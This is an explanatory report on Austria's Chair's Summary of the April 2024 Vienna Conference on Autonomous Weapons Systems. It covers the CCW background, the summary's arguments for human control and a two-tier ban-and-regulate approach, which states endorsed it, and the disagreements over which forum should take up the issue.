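# The Chair's Summary of the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems and Its Reception

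## Why Austria called the conference and wrote its own summary (2014 to April 2024)

The Chair's Summary of the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapons Systems is a document of under three pages that Austria issued on 30 April 2024, at the close of the conference. The international meeting was about weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves. Austria wrote the summary on its own authority, so it binds no state. It drew attention because Austria used it to press for an international legal instrument after ten years of official talks without one, and invited other governments to associate themselves with the text.

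An autonomous weapons system (AWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. The Israeli Harpy, an early example, is a loitering munition, an armed drone that circles over an area until a target appears. The launch crew chooses the area, and the drone's sensor searches it for radar signals. When the sensor detects the right kind of signal, the drone dives onto the radar and explodes without anyone approving that particular strike.

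Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a 'Killer Robots' Treaty* (2024) points out that weapons of this sort have existed for years, but only in a few types, used for limited periods and in limited places. The worry is about future weapons. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, obliges an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. These duties fall on people, so if a machine makes the final selection of a target long after a commander has released it, it is hard to say who made the judgement that the law requires, and harder still if nobody can explain how the software arrived at its choice.

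States have not agreed on a definition of these weapons. Many UN texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Austria rejects the word "lethal", arguing that international humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

Since 2014 states have discussed the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1981 treaty. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes it as a framework treaty. Its separate protocols apply two general rules of IHL, the bans on indiscriminate attacks and on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, to particular weapons. There are five protocols so far, on subjects that range from landmines to blinding lasers, and a sixth could deal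 with AWS.

In 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic called for a treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. A year later Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to adopt national moratoriums. Brazil and France suggested that the CCW take up the matter, and its member states held expert meetings from 2014 to 2016. They then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has met since 2017. The group is open to all CCW members, and other states and non-governmental organisations can attend.

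The group's main product before Vienna was a list of 11 guiding principles, adopted in 2019. States affirmed in these principles that IHL applies to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They could not agree on whether the next step should be a treaty, a political declaration or a clarification of existing law. In 2023 they extended the group's mandate to 2026 and told it to develop elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open what form the instrument would take.

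The pace is slow largely because the CCW works by consensus, which means a text passes only if no member state objects. If a single government objects to a sentence, the others must drop the sentence or leave without an agreed text. Delegations know this beforehand, so they have reason to soften a draft before anyone formally opposes it.

Kmentt (2025), in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, wrote that Russia had used procedural tactics to delay discussion and had rejected even expressions of urgency in the group's reports. Alexander Kmentt is the director of disarmament at the Austrian Foreign Ministry and was a central figure in the Vienna conference, so he is an interested party, but other accounts support his. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation*, named both the United States and Russia among the countries that had blocked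 progress towards binding rules. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" was enough to remove it from the final report of a CCW conference in November 2026.

States that are developing these weapons, and many of their allies, defend the CCW by arguing that rules mean little unless the main military powers accept them, and those powers take part in the GGE. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chairs the group, reminded the Vienna conference that they take part in his statement, *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*. Kmentt replies that states that wait for everyone to agree are meanwhile accepting weapons they believe to be unlawful. Both sides have a point, since the CCW has kept the military powers in the talks, but under a rule that lets each of them block whatever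 the others propose.

Austria also complained that the GGE's scope was too narrow. The group concentrates on IHL, which applies in armed conflict, but police and border guards may also come to use autonomous weapons, and international human rights law (IHRL) is more relevant to their work. The group has also given little attention to the ethics of letting a machine target a person or to the risk of an arms race. Kmentt added that many countries of the Global South are absent from its meetings.

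### From regional meetings to the General Assembly

Austria began to build support elsewhere in October 2022, when it delivered a joint statement on behalf of 70 states in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security. Over the following eighteen months, five countries hosted regional conferences on AWS. Costa Rica hosted the first in February 2023, and Computer Weekly reported that 33 Latin American and Caribbean countries signed its communiqué. Luxembourg and Trinidad and Tobago followed. The Philippines hosted a meeting for the Indo-Pacific in Manila on 13 and 14 December 2023, and Sierra Leone hosted one for West African states on 17 and 18 April 2024, less than two weeks before the Vienna conference.

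Most of these meetings ended with a call for urgent negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. This was possible partly because a group of Caribbean or West African governments can agree on a text without Russian or American approval. The communiqués are limited as evidence, though, because they record the views of regions where few states are building such weapons.

On 5 October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the President of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), added a deadline to the demand. Their Joint Call urged states to negotiate a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions by 2026. The GGE's new mandate also ends in 2026.

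Austria and a cross-regional group of co-sponsors then introduced the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots (2024) puts the number of co-sponsors at 43 states, while Kmentt puts it at 27. The First Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 (Stop Killer Robots, *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*) by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia as the five opponents, and China, Iran and Israel among those abstaining.

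The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December 2023. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), gives 152 votes in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions, with 26 members not voting. Votes in favour fell from 164 in the committee to 152 in the Assembly, mostly because fewer states took a position (167, down from 177). Abstentions rose by three, and Niger was no longer among the opponents.

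The resolution stressed an "urgent need" to address the challenges of autonomous weapons and requested a report from the Secretary-General. It did not call for a treaty, which helps to explain the size of the majority and why the United States did not vote against it. Guterres was to collect governments' views on the humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical questions, and on the role of humans in the use of force. He was also to invite views from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. The report would include the governments' views in an annex and go to the Assembly at its next session, in the autumn of 2024.

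For Austria, this procedure had two advantages over the CCW talks in Geneva. Every UN member could contribute, whereas the CCW had 126 parties at the time, and no state could veto another's submission.

The United States was meanwhile promoting a political declaration on the military use of AI, whose commitments are voluntary and carry no penalty for governments that ignore them. *Diplomatic Debate Over Autonomous Weapons Heats Up* (Klare, 2024) describes two rival meetings. The State Department held the first on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland, for countries that had endorsed the declaration. The second, Austria's, was to consider binding measures as well. Its official aims were to raise awareness of AWS and build momentum for an international legal framework, and Kmentt told Klare that it should also prompt states to send their views to the Secretary-General. On 17 April,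 the Austrian Parliament supported the effort with an all-party motion urging the government to keep working for a treaty.

### The conference of 29 and 30 April 2024

The conference, titled "Humanity at the Crossroads", met in the Hofburg, the former imperial palace in Vienna. More than 1,000 people attended, including delegates from 144 states. In its submission to the Secretary-General, Austria called it the largest global gathering on autonomous weapons so far. Foreign Minister Alexander Schallenberg chaired the conference. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes his opening warning that technology was racing ahead "while politics is lagging behind".

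Austria began the two-day conference with two high-level panels, according to the list of speakers in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems*. One, on the loss of human control, included Spoljaric and the foreign ministers of Bangladesh and Costa Rica. The other, on how to move forward amid geopolitical rivalry, included Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the foreign ministers of Albania and Sierra Leone.

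Four expert panels followed:

- The first was on technology and the future shape of conflict. Its speakers included a defence analyst and the head of Amnesty International.
- The second took up human control and accountability under the law, with the ICRC's chief legal officer and Harold Koh of Yale Law School.
- Human dignity and the ethics of algorithms were the subject of the third, where a UN human rights official sat beside a law professor from Xiamen University in China.
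- The fourth asked what the handling of AWS would mean for relations between people and technology more broadly.

Much of this was deliberately outside the GGE's usual business. Kmentt had said before the conference that Austria wanted a broader discussion than the group's mandate allowed. The choice of moderators also linked the conference to the meetings that had preceded it, since officials from Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica each co-chaired a panel with an Austrian diplomat.

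On the second afternoon, more than fifty states made statements, including Russia, China and the United States, as did NGOs such as Amnesty International and Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law. Klare found near-universal agreement that using autonomous weapons without lasting human control would be incompatible with law and morality. Most of the states represented favoured negotiating a treaty, but others, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, still regarded the CCW as the proper forum.

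### Why a chair's summary

An international conference can end in a negotiated declaration. Delegations bargain over a draft line by line, and the governments that adopt the final text have accepted every sentence. This gives the text political weight even where it has no legal force, but it also means a determined minority can weaken or block it.

In a chair's summary, the person or government presiding sets down what it takes to be the main points of the discussion, and nobody else adopts them. This avoids bargaining over the text, so the chair can write more plainly than the participants could have agreed to. But any government can correctly reply that it never accepted the text. Austria acknowledged this in the summary, which the United Nations later reproduced, writing that the points "represent exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary" and did not affect states' positions.

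Chairs often resort to a summary when negotiations have failed. The World Trade Organization's ministerial conference in March 2026, for example, ended with a chair's summary because members had reached no consensus on decisions (Kanth, *MC14*, 2026). Austria chose this form from the start. At a webinar on 16 April, two weeks before the conference, Kmentt said that there would be no negotiated outcome document and that the chair would send a summary of the discussions to the Secretary-General, according to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024) by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP).

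In his recorded remarks at the webinar, Kmentt did not explicitly say why Austria wrote its own summary, but the circumstances suggest an explanation. A text that needed the assent of Russia, the United States and some 140 other governments would probably have met the same objections as in Geneva, and Austria had called the conference partly to get away from that deadlock. The timetable also left no time for negotiation. The provisional programme, the Vienna Conference's *Humanity at the Crossroads* (2024), contained no drafting session and scheduled two and a half hours for statements, followed directly by half an hour for the closing session and the chair's document. Most of the text must have been ready before the last delegations had spoken. Austria also did not need a joint declaration to get a text into the UN record, because resolution 78/241 allowed it to submit any text it chose.

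Austria had issued a chair's summary before. In December 2014 it hosted a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, with 158 states represented, and published the findings "under the sole responsibility of Austria" (title page, *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons*, 2014). Kmentt chaired that meeting and delivered its summary, according to Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*. Austria also issued a separate national pledge in 2014, which other states endorsed and which had become the Humanitarian Pledge by May 2015, as Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014* notes. The 2024 summary combined these functions. It was both the chair's account of a discussion and a text that governments could join, so a state that wanted to support Austria's call for a legal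 instrument also had to put its name to Austria's version of the debate.

Klare attributes the closing summary to Schallenberg, as chair of the conference. Andreas Bilgeri, an Austrian diplomat who co-moderated the second expert panel, says in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that Kmentt read it out in the hall.

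## What the Chair's Summary says and leaves open (30 April 2024)

The summary that Kmentt read out opens with the dangers of autonomous weapons and the state of the talks. It then lists sixteen bullet points drawn from the panels, followed by an appeal to governments. The United Nations later printed the full text directly after Austria's national submission to the Secretary-General.

Austria defined AWS by the absence of human intervention after activation, so a weapon can count whether it runs on AI or on a simple sensor. The ICRC's *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* contains nearly the same definition, and lists mines, some loitering munitions and missile defence systems among the weapons that already meet it. A weapon whose operator must approve each strike falls outside the definition, even if the operator has two seconds to decide and almost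 always approves. Austria (2025) warned at UN consultations in New York a year later that states could use such "nominal human input" to get round future rules, a risk the summary does not mention.

### Urgency

Austria wrote that the "preventive window" for prohibitions and restrictions was closing. The reasoning is that governments give up a weapon more easily before their armed forces depend on it. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, for example, states renounced small explosive projectiles that technology had only begun to make possible. The Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri wrote in Ethik und Militär that otherwise the most advanced states would create a fait accompli, leaving the world with a patchwork of national policies.

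It was already too late to prevent some of these weapons, however. Mines and missile defences have been in service for decades, and Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, told the conference of alleged uses of autonomous weapons in current conflicts, though she said these reports were hard to verify. Prevention therefore makes sense only for some weapons, such as those that target people or whose software keeps learning after launch. Austria did not make this distinction in the summary.

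The second reason for haste is that "a dangerous autonomy arms race looms". Austria connected this race to speed, since armed forces that wait for human approval react more slowly than those that do not. Each side therefore has a motive to take people out of the decision. Once both have done so, their machines may respond to one another faster than any commander can intervene, and an incident could escalate before anyone has decided that it should. Austria also listed the risks that these weapons will spread to armed groups and that leaders will use force more readily when they can do it from a distance. These mechanisms are plausible, but the summary contains no evidence of how far any of them had developed by 2024.

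Austria called all this "our generation's 'Oppenheimer Moment'". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and later pressed for international control of nuclear weapons. Bilgeri took the phrase to mean that there was still some chance to regulate in advance. The historical comparison is discouraging, because governments failed to agree on such control and a nuclear arms race followed.

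### The argument for human control

"Human control must prevail in the use of force" is the central demand of the summary. Austria put the reasons for it in the first few bullet points, and they form an argument in four steps:

1. The rules of IHL and IHRL address people. A machine cannot answer for breaking them, so nobody can transfer accountability to it.
2. People are responsible for the results of force because they have made an informed, moral decision to use it.
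3. To judge whether a use of force is lawful, they need a sufficient understanding of the weapon, of the conditions in which it will operate and of the likely outcome.
4. If nobody can adequately understand a system, or limit it to a specific context, then nobody can control it. Its use is incompatible with the law and with accountability.

The duty to weigh civilian harm against military gain shows why the third step matters. Spoljaric asked how anyone could weigh the two without knowing exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, where, or when.

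In the same bullet point, Austria also warns of an "accountability gap". Its 2025 remarks explain how such a gap could open even if accountability always stays with people, as the first step holds. A criminal conviction usually requires knowledge or intent, and a commander who could not foresee what the weapon would do may have had neither. If the commander has a defence on those grounds, nobody is liable, because the machine cannot stand trial.

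According to the ICRC, IHL requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not always direct control over the weapon itself. The argument therefore rules out only some autonomous weapons, and it does not require a person to steer the weapon until impact. Richard Moyes of the NGO Article 36 had made a similar case as a panellist at the conference, according to Article 36's *Vienna Conference*. He wanted rules that require personnel to understand their systems and the context of use, limits on that use, and a ban on systems that cannot meet those rules.

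The fourth step is the weak point because it depends on the word "adequately". A government could accept the whole argument and still maintain that its own engineers and officers understand its weapons well enough. Austria gave no test that others could use to dispute this.

The usual name for such a test is "meaningful human control". The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude token control, such as that of an operator who presses a button without knowing what the system has detected. The summary uses the phrase only once, without defining it, where Austria warned that fast weapons may not allow for such control. In its *General statement* (2024) to the GGE, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy had warned that without a clear standard, states would build weapons with oversight that was "meaningful" only in name.

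Still, a treaty might not need the phrase. The ICRC treats human control as a principle that should guide the drafting even if no article uses the words, because concrete limits on targets, time and place can serve the same purpose. Austria did not set out such limits in the summary either, which is the more serious omission.

### The two tiers and the "strong convergence"

Austria proposes the content of the law in two sentences. It says states should explicitly prohibit AWS that nobody can use in line with international law, as well as those that are "ethically unacceptable", and "appropriately" regulate all others. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

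The first tier's ban on weapons that nobody can use lawfully adds little by itself, since such weapons are already illegal, as Austria acknowledged in 2025. States agree that indiscriminate weapons are unlawful, but they disagree about which autonomous weapons are indiscriminate. An explicit ban would be useful because it could settle that by naming the weapons, but the summary names none. The tier's other ban, on ethically unacceptable weapons, would go beyond existing law, but Austria did not define "ethically unacceptable" or indicate who should decide which weapons qualify. Bilgeri wrote that the details of both tiers would be a matter for negotiation.

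Austria claimed "strong convergence" on the prohibitions. Strictly, the claim covers only the first of the two sentences, although Klare reported it as covering regulation too, which is a natural reading. It is also unclear who had converged. Thirteen months earlier, Austria's *Revised working paper* (2023) for the GGE had made the more modest claim of a "growing convergence of views" among "many participating states". The 2024 claim omitted the reference to many states.

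This reflected real agreement. Article 36 counted more than 110 states that had spoken in favour of a binding instrument. But governments could support two tiers and mean different things by them. Bulgaria, which described itself as a strong proponent of the approach, sent its views to the Secretary-General less than four weeks after the conference. Its first tier included systems that operate "completely outside human control" and a responsible chain of command, and it wanted the prohibitions to cover weapons that cannot conform with IHL. It had no separate category for ethically unacceptable weapons. Hardly any armed force would want a weapon outside all human control and command, so a ban on Bulgaria's terms might prohibit very little.

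A United Nations record of CCW talks later in 2024 describes delegations calling for "prohibitions and/or regulations", wording that would allow a state to support regulation without any new ban. Many states seem to have converged on a structure without yet agreeing what to put in it.

### Ethics and the Martens Clause

Austria gave ethics more attention than the GGE had. One bullet point in the summary calls the targeting of people "a most pressing ethical issue". Article 36 quoted the line as "the most pressing" and noted that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had stressed the point in a keynote speech. Either wording expresses concern, but the summary does not follow it with a proposal to ban weapons that target people.

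The summary raises two objections to targeting people with autonomous weapons. The first is bias. A system that distinguishes between groups of people relies on data and algorithms that may reflect existing prejudice, so its errors could fall most heavily on groups that are already marginalised. The second concerns dignity. Austria later explained that a machine that selects a person from sensor readings reduces that person to data points, and so to an object.

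The difference matters for the law because better data might reduce bias, and a government could then argue that a sufficiently accurate system should be legal. The objection from dignity would stand even if the system never made a mistake. Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that killing people with shells or bombs is no more respectful. The ICRC answers that killing by a machine process also weakens the moral agency of the person who uses force, which brings the argument back to human control.

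Austria also noted that countries have begun to regulate automated decisions in civilian life that harm people and come without a human explanation. This implies that it would be strange to demand less of automated decisions to kill.

Austria used the Martens Clause to connect ethics with law. The clause is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. The delegates knew that their rules of war were incomplete, so they stated in a convention's preamble that, in cases the rules did not cover, people would still be protected by international law as it resulted from custom, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Many treaties now contain a version of the clause, including the CCW, which has it in its preamble.

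The clause was meant to fill gaps, so that a commander cannot treat the absence of a specific ban as permission. Austria drew a slightly different point from it, that the law "can develop in relation to societal concerns". It used the clause cautiously, arguing that moral objections are a proper reason for states to make new law but not that the clause already makes autonomous weapons illegal. Austria did not say how anyone would establish what the public conscience requires.

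### "Legal instrument" and "our commitment"

In October 2023, Guterres and Spoljaric urged states to negotiate "a new legally binding instrument" (*Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*). Austria cited this appeal in the summary but paraphrased it as a call for "an international legal instrument", and used the same phrase for the commitment in the closing sentence.

The change may mean very little. An international legal instrument is ordinarily a treaty or a protocol, and a political declaration would hardly qualify. Pakistan used the phrase in the title of a working paper included in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024). Spoljaric asked the Vienna conference for "an effective legal instrument" and, one sentence later, for "a legally binding instrument". Austria's wording is also firmer than the GGE's mandate, which refers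 to an instrument whose nature is undecided. Yet "legal" leaves a little room for argument that "legally binding" does not. Austria may have wanted to make it easier for hesitant governments to join, though the summary contains no explanation.

The summary also leaves unclear whose views it contains. Near the beginning, Austria wrote that the points were the chair's alone, but at the end the summary "affirms our strong commitment" to work for an instrument. "Our" could mean Austria, the states that associate themselves with the text, or everyone who shares the goal. The safest assumption for a government considering joining was that the commitment would become its own.

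The summary is also a selection of points that the chair considered important for future prohibitions and regulations, not a neutral record of the debate. The programme issued by the Austrian Foreign Ministry (2024) had instead promised an outline of the main points from "the presentations and discussions". According to the summary, its points "emerged" from the panels, but the one-page outline of the Vienna Conference had already listed several of them as topics, including the targeting of people, bias, the arms race and the spread of the weapons to terrorists. Some governments argued in the hall that the CCW was the proper forum, but the summary does not record this view.

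### What Austria proposed in its own name

Austria was much more specific in its national submission. The ICRC went further still in the submission it filed in March 2024, before the conference.

| Question | Chair's Summary | Austria's national submission | ICRC's submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the new rules | "International legal instrument" | "Legally binding instrument" | Legally binding instrument |
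| Standard for human control | None | Understand the weapon, assess the context, and set limits on time, area, number of engagements and types of target as needed | Control over the weapon's effects, through limits on its design and use |
| Systems with unpredictable effects | Incompatible with lawful use, but no separate ban | Ban | Ban |
| Systems that target people | An ethical concern | Ban if the targeting violates human dignity and the principles of humanity or the public conscience | Ban in all cases |

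Austria had worked out most of its position by March 2023. In its working paper of that month, it explained that a functional understanding of a weapon means knowing what will trigger an attack, including an unintended one. Users must also be able to trace the outcome back to a human decision, and to interrupt or deactivate the system if it would otherwise keep operating outside the context they had assessed. Austria argued that states should prohibit any system that cannot meet all these conditions.

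Austria could have copied its two prohibitions into the summary but chose not to, probably because a general document would attract more governments.

Even Austria's national submission is ambiguous. It proposes banning systems that select and engage people "in a manner that violates the dignity and worth of the human person". This wording could cover every autonomous attack on a person, which would make the ban as wide as the ICRC's, or only some of them, which would let a government claim that its own weapon respects human dignity.

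### Three weapons, sorted into the two tiers

The following cases are an illustration. None of these weapons appears in the summary.

A warship's missile defence in automatic mode tracks fast-approaching objects by radar and fires at those that match the profile of a missile. It selects and engages targets without further intervention, so it is an AWS under Austria's definition. The crew knows what triggers it, it operates in a small area around the ship, and its targets are objects. Nothing in the summary would place it in the first tier, so it belongs in the second, and states should regulate it "appropriately". Austria did not specify whether this means, for example, that the crew must switch to manual control near a civilian air route. Under the ICRC's proposals, the crew would have to avoid concentrations of civilians and, as far as feasible, be able to supervise the system and shut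 it down in time.

The second weapon is a munition that homes in on radars, like the Harpy, and that its crew has confined to a set area. The crew understands what triggers an attack but does not know which radar the munition will find or who will be near it. The crew can predict the outcome fairly well if the munition flies over empty desert for twenty minutes, but not if it flies over a city for six hours. The first use looks like a case for regulation and the second is probably unlawful, but the hardware is identical. Austria's first tier covers weapons that "cannot be used" lawfully. Because this weapon can be, a ban drafted in those words would not cover the attack on the city. The second tier would have to cover it with limits on area and time, and the summary contains none. The ICRC avoids the problem by drafting its ban to cover weapons "used in such a manner" that their effects are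 unpredictable.

The crew's ability to call the munition back would also matter. Austria's 2023 conditions would require a way to interrupt a munition that might still be active after the assessed context no longer holds. The ICRC would accept a self-destruct mechanism with a back-up that deactivates the weapon.

The third is a drone that attacks people who fit a profile, such as adults carrying rifles inside a marked zone. Under the argument for human control, it belongs in the first tier if its users cannot adequately understand its software. Even if the software is simple and well tested, the drone may fail the legal test, because a fighter who surrenders or is wounded becomes a protected person within seconds and may still match the profile. A government could answer that it will use the drone only where it expects no surrender and no civilians. The drone's classification would then depend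 on whether it is "ethically unacceptable". The ICRC would prohibit it in any event, and Austria's national submission suggests a similar position. Under the summary alone, one state could ban the drone, another could regulate it, and both could claim to be following the two-tier approach.

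## Who joined the summary and who objected (May to August 2024)

### From 20 states to 32

Austria attached the summary to its reply to the Secretary-General, dated 24 May 2024, less than four weeks after the conference. By then 20 states, including Austria, had associated themselves with the summary. The United Nations printed their names above the text: Albania, Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Georgia, Hungary, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Madagascar, Malawi, Peru, the Republic of Moldova, San Marino and Sri Lanka. It added "thus far" after the list, since other governments could still join.

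Three months after the conference, the number of endorsers had reached 30, according to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, a post by campaigners for a treaty. *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots' research unit, Automated Decision Research, gave a total of 32 in August but did not name the newcomers. In October, a pledge at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent repeated the summary's closing commitment almost word for word. Governments and national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies could sign it, but signing did not mean endorsing the summary, so the pledge's signatories do not belong in the same count.

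These numbers are small compared with the 144 states that attended the conference, equal to 14 per cent (20 states) and 22 per cent (32 states) of that total. The first list included three NATO members (Albania, Belgium and Hungary) but no nuclear-armed state. Most of Austria's partners had not joined either. Costa Rica was the only one of the five regional conference hosts that had joined, and only 10 of the 27 states named in the campaigners' post as co-sponsors of the 2023 resolution had done so.

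However, the list is a poor measure of support for a treaty, since more than 110 states had spoken in favour of one. Klare names Germany, Brazil and Mexico among the governments that supported treaty negotiations in Vienna, but none of the three was on the first list, and none is known to have publicly explained why. Germany praised the conference in its reply to the Secretary-General but did not mention the invitation to join the summary.

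Some of these governments may have stayed out because they wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, although Austria named no forum in the summary, and Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Peru joined it while sponsoring a draft CCW protocol. Brazil and Mexico may have felt that they had already said enough, because they had backed a 2023 Ibero-American communiqué that called for a "legally binding" instrument, a firmer phrase than Austria's. But Chile, Costa Rica and Peru had also backed the communiqué, and they still joined the summary.

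Germany may have had a more substantial reason not to join. It told the Secretary-General that the Patriot air-defence system is automatic rather than autonomous, even when it fires without human intervention, because its algorithms are deterministic. The summary's definition makes no exception for deterministic systems, so by joining, Germany would have accepted a text that treats Patriot batteries as autonomous weapons. Some ministries may also have needed more than four weeks, and the fact that some states joined later supports this.

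It was also not entirely clear what a government was joining. Austria invited states to associate themselves with the whole summary, but Article 36 described the invitation as covering its "key points", which might not include the closing commitment. Ireland associated its entire national reply with the summary, which was more than it had to do.

Other governments borrowed from the summary without appearing on the first list. Honduras wrote in its reply that human control "must always prevail", that humankind had reached a crossroads, and that how society regulates harm from technology affects its ability to benefit from technology. All three points are in the summary in nearly the same words. Austria had encouraged this by asking governments to consider the summary's points for their own submissions, so the summary's influence on the UN record extended somewhat beyond the governments on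 the list.

### What the campaigners made of it

The main campaign groups welcomed the summary and immediately called for further action. Stop Killer Robots quoted its lines on human control and dehumanisation, then said that states must "commit to action following Vienna". Human Rights Watch quoted the closing commitment and urged governments to start negotiating a treaty. Steve Goose, its arms campaigns director, rejected the voluntary approach that Washington was promoting, saying that codes of conduct and political declarations "only pave the way for a future of ...".

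Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, covered the conference in its *AWS Diplomacy Report, Vol. 1, No. 1* (2024). The editorial's headline, "Building Momentum to Ban AWS", suggests a larger aim than Austria's two-tier approach. Linney and Tang (2024) called for immediate action in *AI and autonomous weapons systems*, a commentary for the peacebuilding organisation Saferworld, while accepting that fully autonomous "killer robots" might still be some way off. Their position is consistent with Austria's argument about prevention.

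The campaigners wanted more than Austria had offered on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch noted that most supporters of a treaty wanted to prohibit such weapons. On the last afternoon, before Kmentt read out the summary, Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 had invited states that had voiced general worries about ethics and bias to support "a specific prohibition on systems targeting people" (Minor 2024, *Remarks to Vienna conference on autonomous weapons and the challenge of regulation*). Austria's summary raised both worries but did not propose such a ban.

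Yet Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch and Article 36 did not criticise the omission in their published reactions. They probably thought it more useful to quote the sentence to support their position than to attack a text they wanted governments to join.

Some campaigners also read too much into the summary and its growing list of endorsers. In *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, they described the summary as setting out the key parameters of a treaty's substance, and cited its endorsers as evidence that the General Assembly was the best way forward. But the summary leaves most of the substance open, and a government could endorse it without accepting any view about the Assembly.

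### The dispute over the forum

Few governments objected to the summary itself. Russia, China, India, Israel, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom did not mention it in their replies to the Secretary-General. They objected to a new treaty, or to negotiating one outside the CCW. Reaching Critical Will does not list India or Israel among those who made statements in Vienna, so their written replies are better evidence of their views.

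Klare described two camps at the conference. Most states favoured a treaty, and he associated them with the view of Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit. Aguirre called the CCW a "dead end" because of its consensus rule and wanted negotiations in the General Assembly. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States held that the CCW was still the right place. The replies governments sent the Secretary-General that May show that this division mixes the question of whether to make new binding rules with the question of where to negotiate them.

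| Government | On new binding rules | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Existing law already provides the framework | CCW |
| United Kingdom | No gap in existing law | CCW |
| Russia | No convincing grounds for new limits | CCW |
| Israel | Existing law is sufficient | CCW |
| Japan | Wants effective rules, not legally binding ones | CCW |
| India | Leaves the nature of any instrument open | CCW |
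| China | A legal ban on "unacceptable" systems | CCW |
| Germany, France, Italy, Pakistan | A new CCW protocol | CCW |
| Fiji | A treaty, including a ban on systems that target people | General Assembly |

Klare put Germany and Pakistan in the first camp and Italy in the second, but all three wanted a binding protocol under the CCW. Switzerland, also in his first camp, wrote that no other forum seemed better placed to deal with the main aspects of the subject.

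Defenders of the CCW pointed out that the main military powers take part in it and argued that a second forum would fragment the rules. The United States warned that work outside the GGE could produce divergent approaches, and India warned of parallel sets of rules. China feared that a hasty new start elsewhere could undo what states had already agreed. Russia considered it counterproductive to move the subject to any other body, including the UN.

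The worry about fragmentation has some basis. China and Israel insisted that the talks stay limited to "lethal" autonomous weapons, while Austria and Costa Rica wanted to drop the word. A General Assembly treaty and a CCW protocol could therefore cover different weapons.

Fiji answered that it was time to "step outside" the GGE for a forum that could aim higher, move faster and include countries that had never joined the CCW. Egypt blamed the lack of progress on a "misguided belief" among some states that they could keep a lasting military advantage. If Egypt is right, a change of forum would stop those states from blocking an agreement among others, but would not by itself make them willing to accept limits.

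In the summary, Austria took no side on this and called the GGE's discussions "valuable". The dispute was about what should follow the conference, and preferring Geneva was not in itself a reason for a government to stay off the list.

### The objections to new law

Canada did not rule out a treaty, but wrote that it was unclear what gap in the existing rules a treaty would fill. The United Kingdom argued that there is no gap because IHL applies to every weapon, whatever its technology. The United States supported the same conclusion, writing that armed forces had for decades used the Aegis and Patriot defence systems, and homing weapons that lock on to a target after launch, "without legal controversy".

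Austria replied that existing law applies in full but is not developed enough. Finland, which would accept either a political or a legal instrument, said more precisely that states need further regulation to clarify how the law applies to these weapons. The American examples do not settle the matter, because most are systems with well-understood triggers, and the worry in Vienna was about weapons whose users cannot adequately predict their behaviour. Canada came close to answering its own question about the gap when it proposed that states next agree on what human involvement the law requires. If they have not yet agreed on that, it could reasonably be the gap.

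Australia contested the summary's central demand. Automated Decision Research reported that it argued there is "no express IHL requirement" for a weapon to be under human control. Israel went further and denied that international law contains any such requirement. In its view, human control is "not an end in and of itself", only something that may help an armed force obey the existing rules. South Korea wrote that whether compliance requires human involvement depends on the case. Brazil, by contrast, found an implicit requirement for human control in the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm proportionate.

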